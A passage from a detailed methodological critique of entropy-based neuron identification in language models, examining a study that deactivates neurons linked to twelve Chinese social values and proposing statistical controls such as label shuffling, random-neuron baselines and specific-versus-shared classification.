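The assignment rule also affected where the neurons seemed to be. With 1,400 neurons per language, most of the assigned neurons in both models were in the lowest five layers, but those assigned to only one programming language were mostly in the top three layers. A study that counts every assigned neuron and one that counts only exclusive neurons could therefore reach opposite conclusions about where a model handles a category.

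Selecting more neurons increases the effect, up to a point. When Gurgurov and colleagues tried to force Llama-3.1-8B to answer in another language, going from 1% to 2% of neurons added 5.7 points to the success rate, while going from 4% to 5% added less than one.

A wider cut selects neurons less precisely. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* measures selectivity as the damage to the target languages divided by the damage to the others. When neurons were ranked by the paper's own score, which compares whole distributions of activations, selectivity fell every time the cut widened. A good ranking should produce this pattern, since it puts the best candidates first. The pattern also means that no single cut is correct. Researchers have reason to choose a wide cut if they want to change a model's output, and a narrow one if they want to claim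 that the neurons are specific.

### A percentile cut always returns neurons

An entropy cut-off of 1.5% selects the 1.5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, however high that entropy is. It therefore selects the same share of neurons in any model, on any texts, even if none of them is specific to anything.

Take a neuron that fires on 60% of tokens for Justice and 50% for each of the other eleven values. Its rates add up to 6.1, so Justice has a share of 0.60/6.1 = 0.0984 and each other value has 0.50/6.1 = 0.0820. The entropy is

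$$-0.0984\ln 0.0984 \;-\; 11\times 0.0820\ln 0.0820 \;=\; 2.4835$$

The maximum entropy is ln 12 = 2.4849, which would mean a perfectly even spread, and the neuron's entropy is 0.0014 below that. Its effective number of values is 11.98. The neuron will still be selected if most other neurons have an even flatter spread.

With the floor at 0.515, the method would then assign this neuron to Justice alone, because its 60% firing rate for Justice is above the floor and its 50% rate for the other eleven values is below it. If the rate for those eleven were two percentage points higher, at 52%, the same rule would assign the neuron to all twelve values.

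This is less of a worry for languages, because deactivating the selected neurons showed clear differences between languages. For values, Hu and colleagues report the share of neurons they kept but not the entropy at the cut-off, so a reader cannot tell whether their neurons are closer to neuron A from the earlier examples, which has an effective number of 6.3, or to this neuron.

With a fixed threshold on the effective number of categories, researchers could find that a model has no specialised neurons, whereas a percentile cut always selects some. For example, if they kept only neurons with an effective number below 3, they would select none in a model without specialised neurons.

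### Chance makes rare firing look specific

Even a neuron with no preference at all will not fire exactly equally often under each value in a finite collection of texts. Any unevenness lowers its entropy, so the measured entropy of a flat neuron is on average below the maximum. If the texts for the twelve values are equally long and the neuron fires $N$ times in total, independently each time, the expected entropy is approximately

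$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{VAPE}] \approx \ln 12 - \frac{11}{2N}$$

The 11 is the number of values minus one. The approximation works for neurons that fire on a small share of tokens and have a reasonably large $N$. For a neuron that fires on half of all tokens, the shortfall is about half as large.

With 100 firings, the entropy of a neuron with no preference falls short of the maximum by 0.055 on average. With 1,000 firings, the shortfall is 0.0055. At about 3,900 firings, it is 0.0014, the same as for the neuron that prefers Justice by ten percentage points. With fewer firings, a neuron with no preference will on average rank ahead of one with a small but real preference.

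The value study has 6,000 stories for each value. If each story has 200 tokens, that makes 1.2 million tokens per value and 14.4 million in total. A flat neuron that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire 1,440 times, and chance would lower its entropy by about 0.0038. That is far less than neuron A's shortfall of 0.646, so chance matters little if a model has many neurons like A. But it matters a lot if nearly all neurons are close to flat, because the ranking then depends on differences in the third decimal place.

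An activity floor near one half nearly eliminates this problem. In the same collection, a flat neuron that fires on half of all tokens fires 7.2 million times, and the expected shortfall is below one millionth. So how many chance selections the value study's list contains depends largely on its activity floor, which Hu and colleagues do not report.

### A floor near one half excludes neurons that fire on few words

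A floor of 0.515 suits languages better than values, because few of the words in a story about a value concern the value itself. In the bakery story from the first section, perhaps ten or twenty words concern honesty. A neuron that fired on exactly those words would have a firing rate of around 10% for Integrity. The floor would exclude it even if it never fired for any other value and so had an entropy of zero.

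To pass the floor, a neuron must fire on more than half of all the tokens under some value, including words like "the" and "my". To also have low entropy, it must stay mostly silent on stories about other values, which contain the same common words. Few neurons are likely to do both. The floor does not rule out all value neurons, because a neuron that responds to the subject of a whole story rather than to particular words could fire on nearly every token after the opening. But because of the floor, much of the eligible group probably consists of neurons that are active everywhere and fire slightly more often for some values.

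A lower floor would still guard against chance. The shortfall depends on how many times a neuron fires, not its firing rate. A flat neuron needs about 39,000 firings to keep its expected shortfall at a tenth of 0.0014, which is a firing rate of 0.3% in a collection of 14.4 million tokens. A floor at that rate would include the honesty neuron and still exclude neurons that fire so rarely that their scores are mostly noise.

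### Shuffling the labels

Researchers could find out how much of a list is due to chance by shuffling the value labels. They would record how often each neuron fires in each of the 72,000 stories, then reassign the labels at random, with 6,000 stories for each value, so that a story's label no longer depends on its content. They would then recompute every neuron's firing rates and entropy and apply the same floor and cut. They would repeat the shuffle and these calculations many times, but would need to run the model on the stories only once, because the firing counts stay the same.

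A 1.5% cut selects about 6,880 neurons in LLaMA-3-8B even when the labels are shuffled, so researchers need to compare how low the selected neurons' entropies are. If the cut falls at about the same entropy with real and shuffled labels, the real list is no better than noise. If it falls much lower with real labels, researchers can estimate the number of false selections by counting how many neurons score below that entropy when the labels are shuffled. If that count averaged 700, for example, roughly a tenth of the real list would probably be there by chance.

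With this much text, the neuron that fires at 60% and 50% would easily pass the shuffle check, because its preference for Justice is real, though small. Thousands of neurons with preferences too slight to matter would also pass, so researchers would need to report the effective number of values along with the shuffle result.

The shuffling method also matters. Hu and colleagues built the stories for each value around two conflict topics, such as personal interests against social responsibilities for Dedication. Suppose a neuron has no connection to any value, but its firing rate varies by topic, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. With only two topics per value, these differences do not average out, and they lower the neuron's entropy by about 0.0023 on average, more than the real preference for Justice did. Shuffling individual stories would spread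 every topic across all the labels, so this neuron would wrongly appear value-specific. A stricter test would keep each topic's stories together and pair the 24 topics at random to form twelve artificial values. If the real values gave no lower entropies than the artificial ones, the selected neurons would probably be responding to topics.

No published study that uses the entropy score appears to have run either version. Tang and colleagues compared their selected neurons with randomly chosen ones, as did Zhao and colleagues, to test whether deactivating the selected neurons does more damage. This comparison is useful, but deactivating active neurons may do more damage than deactivating random ones even if the active neurons' labels are arbitrary. Hu and colleagues varied the amount of text they used to select neurons. As the amount grew, the neurons' performance in the deactivation test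 first fell and then rose, and it fluctuated more with Chinese texts than with English ones. If chance selections were the only problem, more text should have helped throughout.

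## What happened when the score was applied to twelve Chinese social values?

Hu and colleagues posted their study on 7 April 2025 and revised it on 20 April. No later version with fuller numbers appears to exist. They use the name ValueExploration for their whole procedure, from writing the dilemmas to deactivating the selected neurons.

Deactivating a value's neurons often reduced the models' support for that value, which the study presents as confirmation that these neurons shape the models' preferences. The evidence does not confirm this, mainly because the study lacks comparisons that would show how much of the effect could come from chance or general damage to the model.

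### How GPT-4o-mini wrote the dilemmas

Most earlier collections on social values are questionnaires that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. But social psychologists have found that people's actions often differ from their stated values, so Hu and colleagues wanted the dilemmas in their collection, C-Voice, to present situations in which someone has to choose.

For each value, GPT-4o-mini produced two conflict topics, each with an idea that supports the value set against a tempting alternative. It then wrote the stories on each topic, each with one option that follows the value and one that violates it.

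The collection has 6,000 activation stories for each value, used to select neurons, and 200 evaluation stories for the deactivation test. All the stories are in Chinese and English. The evaluation stories leave out the rationale because it would give the model the approved answer.

The option that violates the value is always motivated by short-term or personal gain, so the dilemmas mostly set a value against self-interest and seldom against another value. A story in which honesty would cost the narrator money therefore measures the model's disapproval of selfishness as well as its support for Integrity. If some neurons contribute to disapproval of selfishness in general, deactivating them could lower support for all twelve values. A story in which honesty would hurt a friend could separate Integrity from Friendliness.

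For each value, the activation and evaluation stories also cover the same two topics. The test can therefore show that an effect carries over to new stories about those topics, but not that it extends to the value as a whole. Hu and colleagues do not describe having human readers check whether the stories express the intended values.

### What the models supported before deactivation

The study used four open models. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 were trained mostly on English text, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and InternLM3-8B-Instruct are stronger in Chinese. All four were instruction-tuned, whereas Tang and colleagues mostly used models that were not.

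Each model read a story with its two options and had to state a percentage of support for each, followed by a brief reason. The instructions prohibited refusals.

The template introduces each story as a dilemma "about" something, with a slot labelled "lang" that may be left over from code for studying languages. If Hu and colleagues filled this slot with the name of the value, the prompt named the value at stake before the model answered. They also do not say whether they varied the order of the two options, or what they did with answers that contained no percentage.

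In English, all four models gave relatively low support to Freedom, Friendliness and Patriotism, and higher support to Dedication, Prosperity and Equality. Mistral had the highest support rates for most values and Qwen2.5 the lowest. In Chinese, support was higher for Patriotism and lower for Prosperity and Dedication. Changing the language affected Mistral and InternLM3 the most.

These differences may not reflect what the models value. GPT-4o-mini wrote separate stories for each value, and some temptations may be easier to resist than others. A low support rate for Freedom could mean that the models value freedom less, or that the violating options in the Freedom stories were more reasonable. Comparing models on the same stories avoids this problem.

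### Deactivating one value's neurons at a time

Hu and colleagues deactivated the neurons for one value, gave the model the evaluation stories for all twelve values, and recorded how each support rate changed. They repeated this for every value, which gave a 12-by-12 heat map for each model and language. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ shows how support for value $i$ changed after they deactivated the neurons for value $j$. The diagonal cells show how deactivating a value's neurons changed support for that same value.

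They highlight the four largest drops and count a value as successfully identified if its diagonal cell is among them. They report that these drops fall mainly along the diagonal in all four models. This can't be true if they highlight four drops in every column, because that would be 48 cells and the diagonal has only twelve. They probably mean that most diagonal cells are highlighted, but they give no count for any model.

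Mistral had more highlighted diagonal cells than LLaMA-3 and larger drops. Hu and colleagues suggest that Mistral was more susceptible because it initially supported the values more strongly. That does not explain why Qwen2.5, which had the lowest support for most values, had larger drops than InternLM3.

Neurons selected with Chinese texts may have had more effect than those selected with English texts because of the larger entropy cut. Hu and colleagues suggest another possible reason: models may be more sensitive to Chinese social values when tested in Chinese. The test stories do appear to have changed language along with the selection texts. Testing each set of neurons on stories in the other language, with equal numbers of neurons in both sets, would separate these explanations.

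### How many successes would chance produce?

Being among the four largest of twelve drops is an easy standard to meet. If the sets of neurons were unrelated to their labels, each diagonal cell would still have a 4 in 12 chance of being highlighted, so on average four of the twelve would be.

This average holds even if some values are easier to disturb than others. If support for the same four values fell most no matter which neurons were deactivated, those four would count as successes and the other eight as failures, so the total would still be four.

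If the twelve diagonal cells are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The study has eight heat maps, one for each combination of four models and two languages, so a high count in one map is less surprising than it would be if that were the only map.

| Successes out of 12 | Probability by chance in one heat map | Probability by chance in at least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
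| 5 or more | 36.8% | 97% |
| 6 or more | 17.8% | 79% |
| 7 or more | 6.6% | 42% |
| 8 or more | 1.9% | 14% |
| 9 or more | 0.4% | 3% |

Seven successes in a heat map would mean that most of its diagonal cells are highlighted, but there is a 42% probability that at least one of the eight heat maps would have seven or more by chance. Across all eight, chance would produce about 32 successes out of 96 on average, and 41 or more only about 3% of the time. Hu and colleagues do not compare their counts with any chance level.

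A stricter standard would require the diagonal cell to have the largest drop in its column. By chance, an average of one diagonal cell per heat map would meet this standard, and four or more would meet it only 1.4% of the time.

### Some values may fall whichever neurons are deactivated

Counting the largest drops in each column can favor the wrong neurons. The table shows hypothetical percentage-point drops in support for three values.

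| Value tested | Justice neurons deactivated | Patriotism neurons deactivated | Dedication neurons deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Patriotism | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Dedication | 11 | 7 | 9 |

Support for Dedication fell more than support for any other value, whichever value's neurons were deactivated. It fell even more when the Justice neurons were deactivated than when the Dedication neurons were, so the Dedication neurons are less of a success than they appear. Support for Patriotism never had the largest drop of any value, but it fell more when the Patriotism neurons were deactivated than when any other value's neurons were.

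Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average of the cell's row and the average of its column, then adding back the average of the whole table:

$$s_{ij} = d_{ij} - \bar d_{i\cdot} - \bar d_{\cdot j} + \bar d$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the drop in support for value $i$ when the neurons for value $j$ are deactivated. Subtracting the row average corrects for values that are easy to disturb, and subtracting the column average corrects for sets of neurons that greatly reduce support for values in general. For Dedication the result is 9 − 9 − 6 + 6 = 0, so its neurons have no specific effect on it. For Patriotism it is 4 − 3 − 5 + 6 = 2, the clearest specific effect on the diagonal.

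Sampling error also affects the ranking. Suppose the change in support has a standard deviation of 15 points across stories. The average over 200 stories then has a standard error of 15/√200, or about 1.1 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A drop of 6 points would not reliably rank above a drop of 4. Hu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how many of the highlighted cells would stay highlighted with new stories.

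### Justice and Rule of Law

Hu and colleagues show that in Mistral, the neurons selected for Justice and Rule of Law overlapped heavily in both languages. They also report that these two values consistently affected each other the most in the deactivation test. Across the twelve values, overlap followed a similar pattern in the two languages.

The overlap and the mutual effect are not independent evidence, because the overlap alone could explain the effect. If many neurons are on both lists, deactivating the Justice neurons also deactivates many of the Rule of Law neurons, which could reduce support for both values. To find out whether the neurons on only one list also affect the other value, researchers would have to separately deactivate the neurons assigned only to Justice, those assigned only to Rule of Law, and those assigned to both.

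Some connection between these values is likely, since the definition of Justice given to GPT-4o-mini includes legal fairness. But shared neurons may not reflect a shared concept, because the score can assign a neuron to several values for other reasons.

### Finished text or the model's own answers?

In the main study, the models processed stories, options and rationales that GPT-4o-mini had written. Hu and colleagues compared this "feeding" strategy with a "generating" strategy, in which the model receives only the story and options, and the researchers record its neurons' activity as it writes an answer. They took the generating strategy from NPTI, a method for giving a model a chosen personality trait by changing the activations of selected neurons.

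The comparison used LLaMA-3 and Chinese texts. Deactivating the neurons found by feeding lowered support rates more, and the paper concludes that feeding is better at finding neurons that influence behaviour.

This is somewhat surprising, because the evaluation also has the model write an answer. Possibly feeding gives a stronger contrast between values, because the rationales always argue for the value, while the model's own answers may be short, mixed or in favour of the other option. But a larger drop could also mean that feeding selects neurons that matter more to the model in general. Comparing the drops on the diagonal with those elsewhere would help distinguish these explanations, as would repeating the experiment on the other three models.

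### Replacing C-Voice with other datasets

In another experiment, on Mistral in Chinese, Hu and colleagues replaced the activation texts for two of the twelve values. They used 6,000 items from BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, for Equality, and 4,000 items from two safety tests, VLSBench and SafetyBench, for Rule of Law.

With replacement activation texts, the effects on Equality and Rule of Law became much smaller. The paper presents this as evidence that C-Voice is of higher quality. But the evaluation stories also come from C-Voice, so only the original activation texts shared the test's format and topics. Such a match usually improves results, whatever the quality of the texts.

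The replacement also meant that the entropy score could pick up differences in text format. Ten values were presented as stories and one as BBQ questions, so a neuron that fires mainly on short questions would have low entropy and could be assigned to Equality. Deactivating that neuron would probably not affect support for equality in a story. A fairer comparison would use texts in one format for all twelve values and test the neurons on dilemmas from a third source.

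### Varying the amount of text

Hu and colleagues also changed the number of activation stories and scored each selection with this formula:

$$\text{Performance} = 0.5\cdot\frac{n}{12} + 0.5\cdot\frac{r_j}{\max(R_d)}$$

The first half of the formula increases with $n$, the number of successes by the top-four standard, and the second half increases with the size of the drops. The appendix defines $r_j$ as the drops for the twelve values and $\max(R_d)$ as the largest decrease, while the main text refers to the total drop along the diagonal. The formula makes most sense if $r_j$ is that total for one dataset size and $\max(R_d)$ is the highest total among the sizes compared.

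On that reading, neurons with no connection to values could score 0.67 at the dataset size with the largest total drop. Four chance successes contribute 0.17, and that size always receives the full 0.5 for the second half of the score, even if the drop is tiny.

The score is also noisy. By chance alone, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of 1.6, and a change of that size shifts the score by 0.07. Hu and colleagues conclude from the later rise in performance that larger datasets improve identification. But without repeated runs on different samples of stories, it is unclear how much of the fall and rise would recur.

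### Could general damage explain the drops?

Deactivating hundreds of neurons may make a model worse at many things, including reading a story and stating a sensible percentage. Suppose the damage makes the model answer at random a fifth of the time, and these random answers average 50%. A support rate of 90% would then fall to 82%, and one of 70% would fall to 66%. Models and values with high initial support would lose the most, even if none of the neurons had anything to do with values.

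General damage would explain why Mistral's drops were larger than LLaMA-3's. It would not produce a strong diagonal, because support for the same values would fall most whichever neurons were deactivated. A diagonal clearly above chance would therefore be evidence of a more specific effect, though a fall in support alone would not.

Research on personality neurons shows how large the damage can be. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied NPTI to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the value study. NPTI changed the activations of about 20,000 neurons for each trait. The model's original accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was 75.4%. It fell by 5 to 66 percentage points, depending on the trait and whether NPTI strengthened or weakened it.

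The damage varied between tests. Scores on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several texts, hardly changed on average, while exact matches on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell by 5 to 6 points. NPTI's answers had an average fluency rating of 9.86 out of 10, so a model can write well after losing much of its ability to reason. Researchers could easily miss the damage if they check only whether the answers read normally or test only one ability.

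Changing fewer neurons reduced the problem but did not remove it. Zheng and colleagues' own method, which selects about 700 neurons for each direction of a trait, still lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 10.3 points when strengthening traits and 5.1 points when weakening them. If the neurons in the value study were spread evenly across the twelve values, each list for LLaMA-3 would be about that size. Adjusting activations and deactivating neurons are different interventions, so the losses may differ, but the number of neurons alone is no reason to assume that other abilities are unharmed.

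### The controls that a deactivation test needs

Hu and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons and no test of unrelated abilities. A random set should have the same number of neurons as the value set, in the same layers and with similar firing rates. Otherwise, changing the value neurons might do more damage simply because they are more active.

One random set is not enough, because a few units can matter far more than the rest. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a model collapse. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, switching off five units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.88 to about 1.5 million. They define neurons more broadly than the value study does, and many of the units they found are in the down projection, so the value study could not have deactivated the same ones.

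Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after they removed one critical unit, 46% after two and almost zero after three. Damage can therefore jump as a set grows, and a random set may or may not contain a critical unit. They chose their units for the damage they caused, so such jumps may be rare in other sets. Repeating the random selection, perhaps a hundred times, would show how much the damage from a random set normally varies.

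Researchers should also deactivate neurons selected using shuffled value labels. If this lowered support rates as much as deactivating the original sets did, the correct labels would not have improved the selection.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this kind of comparison throughout interpretability research. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. The value study's eight heat maps contain 1,152 cells. If researchers tested each cell at the usual 5% level, about 58 would appear significant by chance.

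Controls are just as important when deactivation has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that other parts of a network can take over when researchers remove one. A diagonal cell near zero could therefore mean that the neurons play no part in the value, or that the model can produce the same answer without them.

The value study already collected the data for a further check. The models also gave a percentage for the value-violating option, and the instructions did not require the two percentages to add up to 100. If deactivation lowered support for both options equally, the model became more reluctant to support anything. A loss of support for the value should instead narrow the gap between the aligned and the violating option.

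### What a stated percentage shows about behaviour

The support rate is a self-report, although Hu and colleagues set out to study behaviour instead of self-reports. They use support rates because, they say, safeguards make it difficult to change a model's value-driven behaviour directly. A percentage can show a change too small to alter a decision. If support for returning the money falls from 90% to 80%, the model has changed its answer but would probably still recommend returning it.

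Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles they express in the abstract with their decisions in concrete situations. C-Voice falls between the two because its situations are concrete, but the model rates the options without having to choose or act.

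Models' stated values are only a rough guide to what they do. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial gaps between the two in six models, and the gaps varied with the value, culture and topic. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, looked for such gaps in advice to users. They asked models which of Schwartz's ten values to encourage in a given situation, had the models write the advice, and used another model to judge which values the advice promoted.

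On a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.48 and random labels scored 0.28. Asking the model to reason first lowered its score to 0.43. The imperfect judge may have reduced the measured agreement, but the result suggests that a model of this size can endorse a value and then give advice that does not follow it. GPT-4o often endorsed Benevolence and Self-Direction, but its agreement on both was close to random.

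The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values in 24 models, one from abstract choices between two values and the other from choices in written dilemmas. When the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", the correlation between the rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. When the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so many of their answers were neutral.

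The value study avoids part of this problem, since a model can express indifference by giving both options 50%. But its instructions rule out refusing, and it uses only one wording. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies between models' answers to different forms of a question, though it notes that people are inconsistent too. A drop in support in the deactivation test might therefore depend on the wording. If it appears with percentages but disappears when the model has to pick A or B, the neurons may affect how the model uses the scale.

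A more direct test would count how often deactivating the neurons reverses the model's choice. Another would have the model give advice and ask human readers, who don't know which neurons are off, which option it favours. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had only begun to explore whether the neurons cause value-driven behaviour. Testing larger models would extend the result to more cases, but it would not settle the causal question without measuring behaviour and comparing these neurons with others.

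## Can the score tell a neuron for one value from a neuron for many?

Hu and colleagues take low entropy as a sign that a neuron responds mainly to one value, but a neuron that responds strongly to several values can score just as low.

### A neuron for two values can outrank a neuron for one

Neuron A from the earlier examples fires on 60% of the tokens for Justice and on 5% of the tokens for each of the other eleven values. The table compares it with neurons that fire on 60% of tokens for two, three or four values and on 5% for the rest.

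| Values with a rate of 60% | Combined share of those values | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neuron A) | 52.2% | 1.839 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 70.6% | 1.772 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 1.819 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 85.7% | 1.895 | 6.7 |

The neuron for two values has the lowest entropy, so the score ranks it as the most specific, followed by the neuron for three values and then neuron A. With an entropy cutoff of 1.83, the method would keep the neurons for two and three values and discard neuron A, the only one that prefers a single value.

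The background firing causes this. If we pick one of the neuron's firing tokens at random, as before, we don't know whether it came from a preferred value or a background value, and we don't know which one within that group. If $k$ is the number of preferred values and $q$ is their combined share, the entropy is

$$H = \big[-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)\big] + q\ln k + (1-q)\ln(12-k)$$

For neuron A, the three terms are 0.692, 0 and 1.147. More than 60% of its entropy comes from the last term, the uncertainty about which of eleven background values a token belongs to. For the neuron with two preferred values, the terms are 0.606, 0.489 and 0.677. The second preferred value adds 0.489 because a token could come from either of the two. But it also reduces the background values' share of the summed rates from 48% to 29%, which lowers the last term by 0.470 and the first by 0.086, so the total entropy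 drops by 0.067.

### More background firing favours neurons for more values

The order depends on how often the neurons fire for the values they do not prefer. In the next table, the neurons again have a firing rate of 60% for their preferred values.

| Background rate | 1 preferred value | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.803 | 1.088 | 1.342 | 1.551 | 1.875 |
| 5% | 1.839 | 1.772 | 1.819 | 1.895 | 2.063 |
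| 20% | 2.404 | 2.361 | 2.341 | 2.337 | 2.354 |
| 50% | 2.4835 | 2.4824 | 2.4816 | 2.4811 | 2.4808 |

At a background rate of 1%, the score ranks the neurons as most people would, with the one-value neuron first. That neuron no longer ranks first once the background rate exceeds about 3.2%. At 20%, a neuron for four values has the lowest entropy, and at 50%, a neuron for six does.

Six is half of the list, and this is no coincidence. When a neuron's rates are all similar, its entropy is approximately

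$$H \approx \ln 12 - \frac{s^2}{2m^2}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the twelve rates and $s^2$ is their variance. The score then rewards variance, and the variance of a set of high and low rates is largest when half are high and half are low. A neuron that prefers a single value has eleven nearly identical rates and therefore little variance.

Value stories probably belong near the bottom of the table, since a neuron whose firing rate passes a floor near one half for one value is likely to fire often for all twelve. Among such neurons, the method could systematically select those that separate the values into two large groups, for example because one group's stories are set at work and the other's at home.

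### Shared neurons count as specific several times over

A neuron that fires at 60% for both Justice and Equality passes a floor of 0.515 for each, so it goes on both lists and counts as value-specific on each. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* points out the same problem for languages.

A list of Justice neurons could therefore consist mostly of neurons that also fire for other values. These neurons may explain the overlap that Hu and colleagues found between Justice and Rule of Law. A researcher could use the existing firing rates to separate neurons for one value from neurons for several, by counting how many values pass the floor for each neuron. The original method does not use that count.

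### Scoring the features of a sparse autoencoder

The same paper tests units from a sparse autoencoder in place of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that breaks a model's internal numbers into units that are easier to interpret. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated things, so a neuron for just one language may not exist.

The researchers used autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 16 layers. In each layer, the feed-forward block outputs 2,048 numbers per token. The encoder turns these into 131,072 numbers, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each of the 131,072 positions is called a feature and has its own direction, a fixed list of 2,048 numbers. The decoder approximates the block's output by multiplying each active feature's direction by its activation and adding up the results. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends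 to capture something recognisable. A feature's direction can combine the contributions of many neurons.

The same firing rate and entropy formulas work for features, but the cut-offs have to change. Most features are off on almost every token, so the 95th percentile of their firing rates was 0.0007, compared with about one half for neurons. A floor at that level would exclude almost nothing. The researchers instead kept features that, for at least one of 15 languages, fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the example texts. They assigned each feature to every language where it fired at least half as often as in its top language, and called it language-specific only if it was assigned to a single language.

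This procedure found 540 language-specific features and 503 shared ones among about two million. The researchers still computed each feature's entropy, but the selection steps they describe include no entropy cutoff. Fixed thresholds on the rates determine which features are selected, so the procedure could have selected none.

To test the features, the researchers subtracted a fifth of each feature's highest recorded activation, multiplied by its direction, from the feed-forward block's output. Suppressing one language's features raised perplexity mainly on that language. When they suppressed LAPE neurons the same way, perplexity on other languages rose more. The researchers attribute this difference to features having more unified meanings than neurons. But only the feature lists excluded units shared between languages, which could explain part of the difference. Applying the same exclusion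 to the neuron lists would separate the two explanations.

A second test used the units to identify the language of a text, by counting which language's units fired most. In Llama 3.2 1B, features did almost as well as fastText, a standard tool for this task, and neurons did poorly. In two Gemma 2 models, features and neurons were both broadly comparable to fastText, so the advantage of features depends on the model.

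Some features that passed the strict rule still responded to other languages. One Turkish-specific feature also responded to verb endings common in Romance languages, and a Japanese-specific one fired strongly on parts of Bulgarian words. Firing rates don't always show this, because a feature may fire rarely on a language but very strongly when it does.

The features shared by all 15 languages also affected the model's performance. When the researchers suppressed them twice as strongly as in the main test, perplexity rose by about 10% in English and French and by about 26% in Bulgarian and Turkish. A search for exclusive units would miss these features.

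### Sorting neurons into specific, related and general

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, kept neurons as their units and changed both the score and the labels. Their score is

$$\text{score} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l}\hat p_k\ln\hat p_k \;-\; \lambda\,\max_k p_k$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score favours active neurons over nearly silent ones.

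This change does not help with neurons for several values. All four neurons in the first table have a highest rate of 60%, so the second term lowers their scores equally and neuron A stays in third place. A large $\lambda$ also favors neurons that fire often for every value. A neuron that fires on 90% of tokens whatever the value has the maximum entropy of 2.485, but it would rank ahead of neuron A if $\lambda$ exceeded about 2.15. Zhang, Lai and colleagues set $\lambda$ automatically so that general neurons are not mistaken for specific or shared ones.

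The new labels do more to solve the problem. The researchers select the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and count the languages for which each neuron's rate exceeds the floor, again set at the 95th percentile. A neuron is language-specific if it exceeds the floor for only one language, language-related (their term for shared) if it does so for more than one but not all, and general if it does so for every language. Under these labels, the neuron for Justice and Equality would no longer count as specific to either.

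Zhang, Lai and colleagues tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter models trained for mathematics, using ten languages. They measured firing rates on answers to school mathematics problems instead of ordinary text. In one model, MistralMathOctopus, the average language other than English had 613 specific neurons and 2,006 shared ones, so about 77% of the neurons on its list were shared with at least one other language. English again had far fewer, with 46 specific and 603 shared, and they suspect that many of its neurons count as general.

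Deactivating a language's specific and shared neurons together lowered accuracy in that language more than deactivating only its specific neurons. The researchers conclude that shared neurons contribute significantly to performance. This is plausible, but the combined set is also about four times as large, and a fair comparison would deactivate the specific neurons plus as many random neurons as there are shared ones. They also found, more informatively, that deactivating all of one language's shared neurons did little harm to the other languages. They suggest this is because each language shares its neurons with many others, so no other language loses much.

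Labelling neurons as specific or shared also revealed a change that a single list would have hidden. The researchers trained MistralMathOctopus to make its reasoning in Chinese and German agree more closely with that in English. Average accuracy across all ten languages rose from 57.8% to 63.6%. Chinese and German lost an average of 37 specific neurons each and gained 232 shared ones. The other languages, which were not part of this training, lost 36 and gained 205. Because accuracy rose while the number of specific neurons fell, these results count against treating such neurons as a sign of competence, though they don't prove that sharing caused the improvement.

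### What remains arbitrary

The two repairs sometimes give different results. The next table shows the results of both repairs and the original rule for invented neurons, assuming that each neuron has passed the earlier selection steps and that the activity floor is 0.515.

| Firing rates | Original rule | Specific, related or general | Half of the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice 60%, others 5% | Justice | Specific | Specific |
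| Justice and Equality 60%, others 5% | Justice and Equality | Related | Shared by two |
| Justice 60%, Equality 35%, others 5% | Justice | Specific | Shared by two |
| Justice 60%, others 50% | Justice | Specific | Shared by all twelve |
| Justice 60%, others 52% | All twelve | General | Shared by all twelve |

Counting the values whose firing rates exceed a fixed floor corrects the label of the neuron for Justice and Equality. But a rise in the background rate from 50% to 52% still changes a neuron's label from specific to general. A relative threshold avoids this jump because it compares the neuron's rates with each other. But it also has a boundary, so if a neuron's rate for Justice is 60%, a drop in its rate for Equality from 31% to 29% changes its label from shared to Justice-specific.

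The middle class is also broad. With twelve values, it includes both a neuron for Justice and Equality and one that responds to every value except Patriotism. A neuron's class depends on how finely the list separates values. If a researcher merged Justice and Rule of Law, a neuron for those two would change from related to specific, even though the model was the same.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues repeated the selection on a second set of mathematics problems to check whether their lists were stable. The lists of shared neurons overlapped by 92.3% and those of specific neurons by 80.7%. The list of specific neurons may be less stable because a neuron drops out as soon as one more language passes the floor. Both sets contain mathematical word problems, so lists from more varied texts would probably overlap less.

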